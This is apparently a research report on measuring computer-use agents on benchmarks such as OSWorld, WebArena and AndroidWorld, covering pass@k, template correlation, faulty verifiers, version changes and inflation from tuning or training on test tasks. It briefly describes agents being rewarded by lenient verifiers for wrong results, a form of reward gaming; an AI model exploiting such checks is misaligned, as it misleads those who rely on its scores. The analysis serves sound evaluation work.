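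Repeated runs help compare agents on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their benchmark with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, given a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 had the same standard deviation on OSWorld-Verified, about six runs of each would be enough to detect a 2.6-point gap with the same power. Those runs would help show which model is better at the benchmark's 361 tasks, but not which is better at similar tasks.

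### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate of 60% can describe an agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks, or one that has a 60% chance on every task. Two other measures tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. All-k-pass, which many papers write as pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c out of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates are

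pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

all-k-pass = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction in the first formula is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. Testers average the results over all tasks. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks has a pass@10 and an all-10-pass of 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each task has a pass@10 of 99.99% and an all-10-pass of 0.6%.

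Real GUI agents lie between these extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that Agent S3 with GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of OSWorld tasks (pass@10) and succeeded in all ten on about 36%. The agent therefore failed every attempt on about 22% of the tasks and had mixed results on about 42%.

Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a correct result and safely try again. It overstates what an agent can do if nobody checks the results, or if a failed attempt has already sent an email or paid a bill. An automatic judge can do some of the checking. On the official OSWorld-Verified list, Agent S3 with GPT-5 rises from 62.6% to 69.9% when such a judge picks the best of ten attempts, though a perfect judge could reach 78%. All-k-pass suits work that an agent has to do repeatedly without supervision,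 such as filing a report every night.

Two agents with nearly the same success rate can differ in reliability. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenCUA-32B has a success rate of 34.1% on OSWorld and an all-4-pass score of 15.5%, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has a success rate of 33.9% and an all-4-pass score of 21.6%. RoTS-32B, which the researchers trained to recover from mistakes, has a success rate of 47.4% and an all-4-pass score of 33.8%.

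An overall score can also stay steady across runs while results on single tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent whose quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Gains on some cases largely cancelled losses on others.

Some of this instability comes from the tasks. When an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent may switch between them across runs, but only one passes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove randomness from the models by setting the temperature to zero and using software that keeps servers from adding variation. All-3-pass on OSWorld rose for two models but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Rewriting the instructions to state what the verifier checks helped GPT-5 more, raising its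 all-3-pass from 45.4% to 57.6%.

### Tasks that share a template

Rawles and colleagues ran their 2024 agent on all 116 AndroidWorld templates with three different seeds, and it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. Each new seed also meant a new run, so these scores reflect both variation between instances and variation between runs. To separate the two, the team ran a few templates 20 times each with a single seed and 20 times each with changing seeds. The agent failed every single-seed trial of some tasks that involved adding or editing an entry, but sometimes completed them when the seed changed. The difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and for editing a note.

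Someone who tested only the first instance would have concluded that the agent could not add an expense. Agents that now score above 90% have less room for such swings, so the 2024 results are not a reliable estimate of the effect's size today.

New instances reduce this source of error, but they are not as good as new templates, because an agent that can't find the "add expense" button will fail every instance. The design effect measures the loss. Suppose that a template has m instances, that each result has variance V, and that the results of any two instances have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains m terms of size V and m(m − 1) terms of size rV, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

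V/m × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The second factor is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if the tasks were independent. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, an average of 3.37 each. If the correlation within templates is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2.37 × 0.5, or 2.18, and the effective sample size is about 370. The 95% interval for a score of 50% is then ±5.1 points, compared with ±3.4 points for 812 independent tasks. WebArena would be about as precise as OSWorld, which has fewer than half as many tasks.

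The value of 0.5 is an assumption. The true correlation depends on the agent and on how much the instances of a template differ. The table shows how much the correlation matters.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective sample size of WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 812 |
| 0.25 | 1.59 | 510 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 372 |
| 0.75 | 2.78 | 292 |
| 1 | 3.37 | 241 |

These figures assume that all templates have the same number of tasks. Uneven numbers usually make the effective sample size smaller.

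Running each of AndroidWorld's 116 templates with ten seeds produces 1,160 tasks, but if results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is only 211. Even with unlimited seeds, it would never exceed 232.

Testers who have the results for each task can estimate the error without assuming a correlation by using the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of tasks. For WebArena, a program draws 241 templates at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 241, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then computes the success rate over all the tasks in the drawn templates, counting a template's tasks again each time it is drawn. The program repeats this several thousand times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the success rates is the 95% confidence interval.

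An ordinary bootstrap resamples individual tasks, which treats related tasks as independent and gives an interval that is too narrow. McNemar's test also wrongly treats tasks as independent when they share templates. When comparing two agents, computing the difference between their scores in each resampled set keeps the benefit of pairing.

Which groups to draw depends on the claim. Drawing templates suits a claim about new tasks on the same websites. A claim about new websites requires drawing whole sites, but WebArena has only six, and the method works badly with so few groups. By a rough calculation, its interval is about a fifth too narrow with nine applications of equal size.

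### Tasks that share an application

The number of applications matters most when someone claims that an agent can use software outside the benchmark. Each application then counts as one example, so the sample size is in effect the number of applications, which is often between 5 and 20 for the main benchmarks. More tasks in LibreOffice Writer give a better estimate of the agent's skill in Writer, but they give little information about its skill in a program it hasn't tried.

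The following table assumes that an agent's true success rate has a standard deviation of 15 points between applications and that the benchmark has unlimited tasks in each one, so the only error left is V_app/A. The intervals use a multiplier larger than 1.96 on the standard error because testers have to estimate the variation from the same few applications. With nine applications, the multiplier is 2.31.

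| Applications or sites | Benchmark with this many | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | WebArena | 6.1 points | ±15.7 points |
| 9 | OSWorld | 5.0 points | ±11.5 points |
| 11 | WindowsAgentArena | 4.5 points | ±10.1 points |
| 20 | AndroidWorld | 3.4 points | ±7.0 points |
| 100 | | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |

The interval for OSWorld is more than twice as wide as the one based on its 361 tasks alone, and adding tasks without adding applications would not narrow it. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because three of the nine applications are LibreOffice programs with similar menus, so they count for fewer than three independent examples. Many OSWorld tasks also use several applications at once, so the groups overlap.

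The figure of 15 points is an illustration, and a benchmark with few applications can't provide a reliable estimate. With nine applications, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the measured value, even if the score in each application is exact. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, divides the variance of its scores among categories, subcategories, templates and instances. It has six categories, and the paper warns that the variance assigned to categories describes only those six and is not a precise estimate for a wider population.

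Someone who will use an agent only in the nine OSWorld applications can ignore V_app, because the agent will not run on any other software. For that person, OSWorld's 361 tasks are better evidence than 361 tasks spread over 100 other programs.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a large analysis of agent leaderboards, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on what adding tasks can achieve. They used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that splits the variance of scores by source, and looked at harnesses and whole benchmarks, not applications. They examined how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, defining reliability as the share of the variance in measured ability that reflects lasting differences between models.

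On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, reliability was 0.148, and unlimited similar tasks would raise it to only 0.153. Most of the uncertainty came from the harness, because the same models ranked differently in the two available harnesses, and adding tasks cannot average out that difference. Across the nine benchmarks in the main analysis, unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to reliability.

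Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures show that the limit in the formula can matter in practice and that a tester can reach it with a benchmark of ordinary size, but they don't measure how much GUI agents vary between applications.

### How to divide 1,000 attempts

Suppose that a tester can afford 1,000 attempts and wants to know how well an agent will do in new applications. At the prices on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, that many attempts at OSWorld 2.0 tasks would cost between about $1,700 and $25,000. The agent's true success rate is 70%, so the total variance of one attempt is 0.21. Each task has its own template, which combines the template and instance terms into a single task term. The example uses two sets of assumed variances:

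- Similar applications: V_app is 0.005, V_task is 0.135 and V_run is 0.07. The agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 7 points between applications.
- Varied applications: V_app is 0.04, V_task is 0.10 and V_run is 0.07. The standard deviation between applications is 20 points.

With ten applications, 100 tasks in each and one run of each task, the variance for similar applications is 0.005/10 + 0.135/1,000 + 0.07/1,000, or 0.000705. The standard error is the square root of this, 2.7 points. The table gives the standard errors for this and other plans, all with 1,000 attempts.

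| Applications | Tasks in each | Runs per task | Similar applications | Varied applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 3.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 2.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |

The formula for independent tasks would give a standard error of 1.4 points for every plan. With ten applications, replacing repeated runs with new tasks reduces the standard error a lot if the applications are similar, but only a little if they vary widely. In that case, even unlimited tasks in those ten applications would leave a standard error of 6.3 points, so only adding applications would help much.

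The table treats new applications and tasks as free, which they aren't. The best number of tasks per application depends on what each costs to prepare:

tasks per application = √((cost of an application/cost of a task) × (V_task + V_run)/V_app)

If an application costs as much to prepare as 50 tasks, it is best to have about 45 tasks per application when applications are similar and 15 when they vary widely. A similar formula gives three or four runs per task as the best choice, under either set of variances, if writing and checking a task costs as much as 20 attempts at it. Repeated runs therefore make sense for a team that writes expensive tasks by hand, although one run per task gives the lowest error for a fixed number of attempts.

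Most testers use an existing benchmark and can't add to it. OSWorld has nine applications and 361 tasks, so about 1,000 attempts allow three runs per task. Doing three runs instead of one lowers the standard error for new applications from 3.4 to 3.2 points if applications are similar, and from 7.0 to 6.9 points if they vary widely.

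## Faulty tasks and changing benchmark versions

Some benchmark tasks are impossible to complete as written, and some have verifiers that reject correct results or accept wrong ones. Adding tasks or runs makes a score more precise but doesn't correct these errors, which recur for every agent on every run. Developers can repair faulty tasks, but scores from before and after a repair are then hard to compare.

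### Why faults matter most at high scores

One faulty task can change a score by 0.3 percentage points on OSWorld's 361 tasks, 0.9 points on OSWorld 2.0's 108 and 2 points on a set of 50. The share of faulty tasks also varies more by chance in a small set. Suppose 10% of the tasks a team writes are faulty. A set of 361 then has 36 faulty tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about six (1.6% of the set), while a set of 50 has five, with a standard deviation of about two (4.2%). Writing more tasks reduces this variation, but on average 10% of them will still be faulty.

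Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, or roughly 36, have serious errors. The best agent in 2024 failed about 324 tasks, so the faulty ones could explain at most 11% of its failures. Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, failed only about 50. If those included all 36 faulty tasks, the faults would account for about 70% of its failures, and it would have solved about 96% of the other 325 tasks.

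Some verifiers are too lenient, so faulty tasks don't necessarily cap the score at 90%. If Fable 5 had passed all 36 faulty tasks without deserving to, its success rate on the rest would be only about 84%. If it had failed all 36, its success rate on the rest would be higher than its overall score. Both cases are extreme, but the range between them is wider than the 95% confidence interval for sampling error, which runs from 82.0% to 89.2%.

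A task that no agent can pass lowers two agents' scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, but an ambiguous task can favour the agent that happens to interpret the instruction as its writer did. Fable 5 completed about nine more tasks than Claude Opus 5, so a few ambiguous tasks could account for much of its lead.

### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

One of the review's authors categorised every OSWorld task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the percentages reflect how often the two agreed. They reviewed a version from after the major repair of July 2025, so the repair either missed or introduced the errors they found.

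Some verifiers were too strict. One task is to find rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the verifier also requires pick-up and return at 12 noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Another is to calculate a median price, but the stored answer is 24.93 and Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Other verifiers were too lenient. One task is to zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big, but the verifier accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.

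The 10% figure depends partly on judgement. One instruction tells the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. One author considered this task fatally ambiguous, and the other thought the intended meaning was clear enough. The reviewers were generally more forgiving of an instruction when they knew the conventions for that kind of work.

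About 8% of the 361 tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore pass about 29 tasks.

About 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the internet. The verifier for a hotel search on TripAdvisor looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. XLANG Lab also found websites that showed agents a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) or blocked visitors from some countries. The same agent can therefore get different scores depending on when and where the test runs.

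An agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal. For another 30%, it can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, a short script can fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. This is a legitimate way to do the work, but a higher score may come from better programming. The overall score is therefore less informative for a buyer whose software can't be controlled by scripts.

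### How often verifiers wrongly fail an agent

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified. Reviewers used each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots to decide whether the agent had really failed, the verifier had rejected a correct result, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. Two AI models labelled all 150 failures. Two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause.

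The verdict was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the verifier had rejected a correct result, and in the other seven the task was broken. For OSWorld, ten of the 57 failure verdicts were wrong (17.5%), but with so few cases the Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 29%. The verifier had rejected a correct result in eight of the ten, and the other two came from broken tasks, one of which involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

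The result also depends on who reviews the failures. On the 104 failures that every reviewer labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one AI model to 20.2% for one group of people. These 104 included all the cases on which the models had disagreed, so reviewers would probably agree more often on a typical set.

The audit and the Epoch AI review are roughly consistent. If the audited agents had failed 40% of OSWorld's tasks, for instance, wrong verdicts on 17.5% of those failures would affect 7% of all tasks. Epoch AI's 10% also includes tasks on which a verifier passes wrong results. Dong and colleagues did not check any recorded successes, so their audit doesn't measure how often that happens.

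### From the observed score to the true one

Two error rates link an agent's true success rate, s, to its observed score. Let a be the share of correct results that the verifier fails, and b the share of wrong results that it passes. The observed score consists of the correct results that pass plus the wrong results that pass:

observed score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

Solving for s gives

s = (observed score − b)/(1 − a − b)

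Suppose a verifier rejects 5% of correct results and accepts 5% of wrong ones. An agent with a true success rate of 90% then scores 86.0%, with 85.5 points from correct results and 0.5 from wrong ones. An agent with a true rate of 10% scores 14.0%. The verifier's errors lower high scores, raise low ones, and shrink the gap between any two agents by a tenth.

For a strong agent, the share of correct results marked as failures (a) matters more than the share of incorrect results marked as successes (b), because most of the agent's results are correct. Suppose the observed score is 86%. If b is 5%, the true success rate is 85% when a is zero and 95% when a is 10%. If a is 5%, raising b from zero to 20% lowers the estimated true rate only from 91% to 88%.

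The audit's percentages can't be used as the value of *a* in this formula, because Dong and colleagues measured the share of recorded failures that were wrong, which rises as agents improve. In the example with 5% error rates, wrong verdicts make up 5% of the recorded failures of an agent that truly succeeds half the time, but 32% for the agent with a true rate of 90%. An audit of weaker agents' failures can therefore badly understate the share that are wrong for the current leaders.

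The formula also assumes that both error rates are the same for every agent. An agent that often finds unusual but correct solutions will have a higher value of a than one that works the way the task writers expected. Broken tasks have no correct result for a verifier to accept or reject, so the simplest solution is to remove them before calculating the score.

### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

In the July 2025 repair, XLANG Lab changed many verifiers to accept several correct solutions and to ignore harmless differences, such as a dollar sign in a column of prices. It replaced some websites that blocked agents, moved the dates of booking tasks and made the set-up software wait for programs to load. It also began running agents itself and publishing the results, because some users had altered tasks in their own copies to get higher scores.

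These changes removed many known causes of wrong verdicts, but the rise in scores does not measure their effect, because agents also improved over the same period. Measuring it would require running the same unchanged agent on both versions. XLANG Lab asks users of the latest version to compare their results only with the new results.

XLANG Lab and Epoch AI disagree about how much changed. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed verifiers and edited task descriptions only when necessary. Epoch AI reports that the release changed most of the instructions, and that later edits changed about another 10%. Many people still call the repaired benchmark "OSWorld", so the name alone doesn't identify the version.

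The human score of 72.36% comes from the original 2024 tasks. People may have failed some of them because of faults that XLANG Lab has since repaired, so they might do better on the current version. Part of agents' current lead over people could therefore come from the repairs.

The choice between 361 and 369 tasks has a smaller effect. An agent that completes 310 of the 361 tasks scores 85.9%. On all 369, it would score 84.0% if it failed all eight Google Drive tasks and 86.2% if it passed them all. Those two scores differ by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the 2.6-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. XLANG Lab asks testers to state which set they used.

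### Several OSWorld 2.0 scores for one model

OSWorld 2.0 results can also differ because testers choose between the full-completion score and the partial score, and because the benchmark has had several releases. According to Steel.dev, the releases of 24 June and 8 August 2026 differ in both tasks and grading, and OpenAI and Google tested their newer models on an offline subset. The table shows four results for Claude Opus 5.

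| Result | Conditions | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average of five runs | 70.57% | – |
| OpenAI's comparison table | Offline subset | 70.2% | – |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Maximum effort | 68.31% | 31.43% |
| Snorkel AI, higher entry | Maximum effort | 77.67% | 44.33% |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which calls it a "first-attempt success rate". Steel.dev identifies it as a partial score, and the model finished fewer than half of the tasks in Snorkel AI's two entries, but a reader could easily take Anthropic's label to mean that it finished 71% of them.

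Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists the same model, effort and tool setting for its two entries, but their full-completion scores differ by 13 points. If each entry is a single run, the higher score must be 43 of 97 tasks, because no other fraction with up to 108 tasks, the full set, rounds to 44.33%. The lower score fits 33 of 105. Missing tasks can't explain the whole gap, because the scores would still be 39.8% and 33.3% if the 11 tasks missing from the higher entry were all failures and the three missing from the lower entry were all successes. The two entries may use different releases of the benchmark.

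The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks higher. In the benchmark team's runs, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.8 with standard tool calls (49.5% to 49.33%), but Opus 4.8 led on full completion, 18.5% to 13.0%. Partial scores are useful to developers who want to see progress on long tasks, while full completion matters more to someone who needs finished work.

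Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra second with 72.6% and Opus 5 third with 70.6%. The first score comes from modified tasks and grading, and the second from the offline subset, but the leaderboard has no note about either. Testers also combine runs differently. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, whereas Anthropic averaged five for Opus 5. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three will be about 1.3 points above the average.

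### The case for repairs

Epoch AI praises the effort to correct OSWorld's errors but objects to frequent edits to a benchmark used to track progress. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even though agents haven't improved. Leaving known faults unrepaired would keep the test constant, but at current scores those faults could cause a large share of the remaining failures. Developers would then have a reason to train agents to satisfy faulty verifiers. The case for repairs is therefore strong, as long as each version has its own name and testers don't mix results from different versions.

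Fixing mainly the faults that users report may make a benchmark's verifiers too lenient overall. Much of the feedback on OSWorld came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. These companies have good reason to investigate tasks that their agents failed unfairly, but less reason to look for undeserved passes. *OSWorld 2.0* describes checks for both kinds of error before release. In one case, an agent could get credit for a driving route when the task asked for the shortest walking route, because the verifier checked only the points along the way.

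Rerunning older agents after a repair makes their scores comparable with newer ones again. Anthropic did this for GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, after fixing a bug in its own software that had cut some files short. A full rerun on OSWorld 2.0 is expensive, but if only the verifier has changed, testers who saved each machine's final state can rescore the old runs without running the agent again.

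## Tuning and training on public test tasks

Developers can test their agents on a public benchmark repeatedly. They can use the results to choose between models, rewrite a prompt or train an agent, and then report a score on the same tasks. This test-set reuse makes the score too high as an estimate of how the agent does on other tasks, though it is still a correct record of how the agent did on the test. Repeated runs don't average out this bias, because reuse pushes scores upwards, while sampling error raises some and lowers others.

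### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose that a developer tries ten versions of a prompt on OSWorld and reports the best score. All ten are equally good, so their scores differ only because of run-to-run variation. Let x be a score's distance from the true success rate, in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a normally distributed score falls below x. The best of k scores is below x only if all k of them are, so

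P(best of k scores is below x) = Φ(x)^k

The median of the best score is the x that makes this probability 50%. For ten versions, Φ(x) must equal the tenth root of 0.5, or 0.933, which gives x = 1.50. The average is slightly higher, because the best score is occasionally far above its usual level. With φ(x) for the height of the normal curve,

average of the best = ∫ x × k × Φ(x)^(k−1) × φ(x) dx

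This comes to 1.54 standard deviations for ten versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

Agent S3's OSWorld scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much noise, the best score among equally good versions is too high by an average of 2.3 points for ten versions, 2.8 for 20 and 3.8 for 100. A developer would need to try about 15 such versions to produce an average lead of 2.6 points, which is the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

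Small benchmarks make the problem worse. If the variation per task is the same as in Agent S3's runs, as the table assumes, the noise grows as the number of tasks shrinks.

| Tasks | Benchmark of this size | Run noise | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | 4.0 points | +6.2 points | +7.5 points |
| 108 | OSWorld 2.0 | 2.7 points | +4.2 points | +5.1 points |
| 116 | AndroidWorld | 2.6 points | +4.1 points | +4.9 points |
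| 361 | OSWorld | 1.5 points | +2.3 points | +2.8 points |
| 812 | WebArena | 1.0 points | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the standard deviation is τ for the true success rates and σ for the noise, the expected share of the lead that comes from noise is σ²/(σ² + τ²). When both are 1.5 points, the best of ten variants leads the average by about 3.3 points, and half of that lead is expected to be noise.

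Developers also tune agents step by step, keeping each change that raises the score, and this can inflate a score much faster. Suppose that each change to a prompt flips the results of ten OSWorld tasks, that each flip is equally likely to fix a task or break it, and that no change helps on new tasks. Keeping only the changes that raise the score adds about 1.2 tasks per attempted change, so 20 attempts add about 25 tasks, or 7 points, even without any run-to-run variation. On a set of 108 tasks where each change flips three results, 20 attempts add about 14 points.

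Rerunning the final version and reporting only the new score removes the luck of a single run but not the 7 points in this example, because the prompt still suits those 361 tasks. To avoid both kinds of bias, a developer has to tune on one set of tasks and report a score on held-out tasks, which are not used to train or tune the agent.

Some published scores look too high. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran agents up to five times each on WebArena and on HumanEval, a programming test. Many published scores were higher than the best rerun. An ordinary run has a one-in-six chance of beating five others, so chance alone is unlikely to explain many such cases. Selection is one possible explanation, but the researchers also found scoring bugs that marked failed tasks as passed.

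### Rules written for the benchmark

Developers who can read the test tasks can write rules for them. In mid-2024, an agent called STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it contained hand-written procedures for WebArena's tasks. For example, several tasks require the agent to open a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, and STeP had a rule to add "/user/" and the user name to the site's address.

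That rule works until the site changes its address format. A task may need dozens of such rules, so small risks add up. If each of a task's 30 rules has a 1% chance of failing after a redesign, the agent fails about 26% of the time. None of the rules would apply to entirely new websites, where Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP's score to be drastically lower.

Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating. The developers wanted to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, and the design suits that goal. A company that needs an agent for one internal website might want such a design. But the leaderboard will mislead anyone who uses it to judge how well agents browse the web. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing this, because designing a test without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they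 reviewed, only five had suitable held-out material or plans to add it. Among the eight meant to cover a whole domain, such as web browsing, only one did.

Rules can also be built into the software around a model. An agent passes OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks by declaring failure. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ARPO* that earlier tests had replaced an agent's last action with a declaration of failure whenever the agent ran out of steps. This rule can stop an agent from running endlessly, but it also gives the agent credit for impossible tasks that it never recognised as impossible. Without the rule, the score of UI-TARS-1.5, a small GUI model from ByteDance, fell from 23.5% to 18.2%, a loss of about 20 tasks.

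### Training on the test tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This requires tasks with working verifiers, which take a lot of work to write, so researchers often train on the tasks in public benchmarks. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the benchmarks' lack of a separate set of training tasks.

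Lu and colleagues had UI-TARS-1.5 attempt every OSWorld task 16 times and kept the 128 tasks that it completed at least once. They trained the model on those tasks for 15 rounds, with eight attempts per task in each round, or about 15,000 in total. If every attempt at a task failed, the training software added a stored success from an earlier round. The model's score on the whole benchmark, including the 128 training tasks, rose from 23.5% to 29.9%.

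A second experiment shows how much of such a gain can come from practice on the test tasks. The researchers trained the model on 32 of the 128 tasks and tested it separately on those 32 and the remaining 96. Its successes rose from 14 to 26 on the trained tasks, but only from 53 to 54 on the others. The gain on the trained tasks is statistically significant regardless of which individual tasks switched between success and failure (p is at most 0.023 by McNemar's test). If the paper had reported only a combined score for all 128 tasks, it would have shown a rise from 52% to 63%, although 12 of the 13 additional successes were on trained tasks.

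*STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons for a training method unrelated to the WebArena agent STeP. It gives scores for the trained tasks and for the whole benchmark, so readers can work out the scores on untrained tasks by subtraction.

| Study | Benchmark | Trained tasks | Score on them | Untrained tasks | Score on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OSWorld | 32 | 43.8% → 81.3% | 96 | 55.2% → 56.3% |
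| Chen and colleagues | OSWorld | 128 | 41.4% → 62.5% | 241 | about 3.7% → 3.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | AndroidWorld | 43 | 29.8% → 47.6% | 73 | about 30% → 45% |

In Chen and colleagues' test on OSWorld, the whole gain came from the trained tasks. They point out that the comparison between trained and untrained tasks is uneven because, like Lu and colleagues, they trained on tasks that a model could already sometimes complete, so the hardest tasks were left untrained. Lu and colleagues' second experiment doesn't have this problem, since all 128 of its tasks had passed the same filter.

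On AndroidWorld, by contrast, scores on untrained tasks rose nearly as much as scores on trained ones. Chen and colleagues had picked the training tasks at random, with at least one from every app, and the model apparently learned something about the apps that helped with other tasks. But the gain on untrained tasks depended on the training method. Two other methods in the same paper raised scores by 3.5 and 9.4 points on trained AndroidWorld tasks, but by only about 0 and 1 point on untrained ones. Training on test tasks can therefore inflate a score by a few points or by more than 30, and a reader can't tell which from the overall score.

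Other papers report only a combined result. In *AppVLM*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) repeatedly collected a small model's successful attempts at AndroidWorld tasks and trained the model on them. Its score on 82 of the 116 templates rose from 11.4% to 37.8%. The paper compares this with GPT-4o agents, which scored between 22.0% and 41.9% without this training. The test used three random seeds, but the description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the training data excluded them.

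The researchers also tested the model on AndroidControl, a set of recorded human demonstrations, by checking whether it predicted the person's next action. Training on AndroidWorld raised the model's score on that benchmark by 26 points, but its accuracy on unseen apps in AndroidControl fell from 65.4% to 62.2%. The researchers attribute the drop largely to differences in how the two tests handle actions such as waiting.

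Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents via Decoupled Training*, trained DART-GUI-7B on OSWorld. It scored 42.13% on the same benchmark, 14.61 points more than the model they started from. Their software tracked the success rate on each task, gave harder tasks more attempts, and stored successful attempts at the hardest tasks for reuse. The 42.13% score doesn't separate tasks used in training from held-out ones.

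Tuning and training on public test tasks are legitimate ways to study training methods. Two methods trained on the same tasks can be compared fairly, at least on how well they learn those tasks. The comparison becomes unfair when a leaderboard places such a score next to that of an agent that never practised on the test. Some researchers avoid this problem. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, describes a method for producing training data from recorded OSWorld solutions and reports results only on tasks that the team didn't use to produce the data.

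Training on test tasks also magnifies the effect of faulty verifiers. An agent trained with the OSWorld verifier that accepts any lower zoom level gets the same reward for making a spreadsheet unreadably small as for choosing a sensible zoom level, so the reward doesn't teach it to keep the spreadsheet readable.

### Generated training tasks that resemble the test

Developers who avoid the test tasks can still train on close copies of them. AI models can now write thousands of training tasks, and some of these tasks may match test tasks by accident or because the developers used the benchmark as a template. Gu and colleagues criticise two earlier projects for generating training tasks without checking for such leakage.

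Training data can still teach the solutions to test tasks after developers remove exact copies of the test instructions. One OSWorld instruction is to fill the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet with the value above. A training task with the instruction "copy missing entries down from the previous row" would share almost no words with it but teach the same solution. A useful check would also compare the starting files and the results that the verifiers accept. Developers could then remove the close matches from the training data, or report a separate score on the test tasks without close matches.

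*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a gain without such a check. The researchers' software generated 32,112 tasks in 110 applications, and they used about 11,000 of these tasks for reinforcement learning. Before a task was accepted, AI models rated it for consistency, feasibility, clarity, difficulty and the risk that an agent could cheat. They did not rate its similarity to benchmark tasks.

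The smaller of their two models gained 7.6 points on OSWorld-Verified and 3.7 on WebArena, and the larger one gained 10.4 and 2.0. The 94 web applications in the training data do not include WebArena's sites, so the WebArena gains are good evidence of some wider improvement. The training data also includes desktop programs for office work, image editing and software development, which are OSWorld's main subjects. Practice in these could have contributed to the larger gains on OSWorld and would be a real benefit to users. Near-copies of test tasks could also have contributed, and the effects can't be separated using these two scores alone.

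The paper also plots the OSWorld-Verified score throughout training. These plots are useful for research, but each saved version of the model is another variant to choose from. A developer who picks the version with the highest test score gets a higher score from noise as well as from any real improvement.

### Answers on the internet

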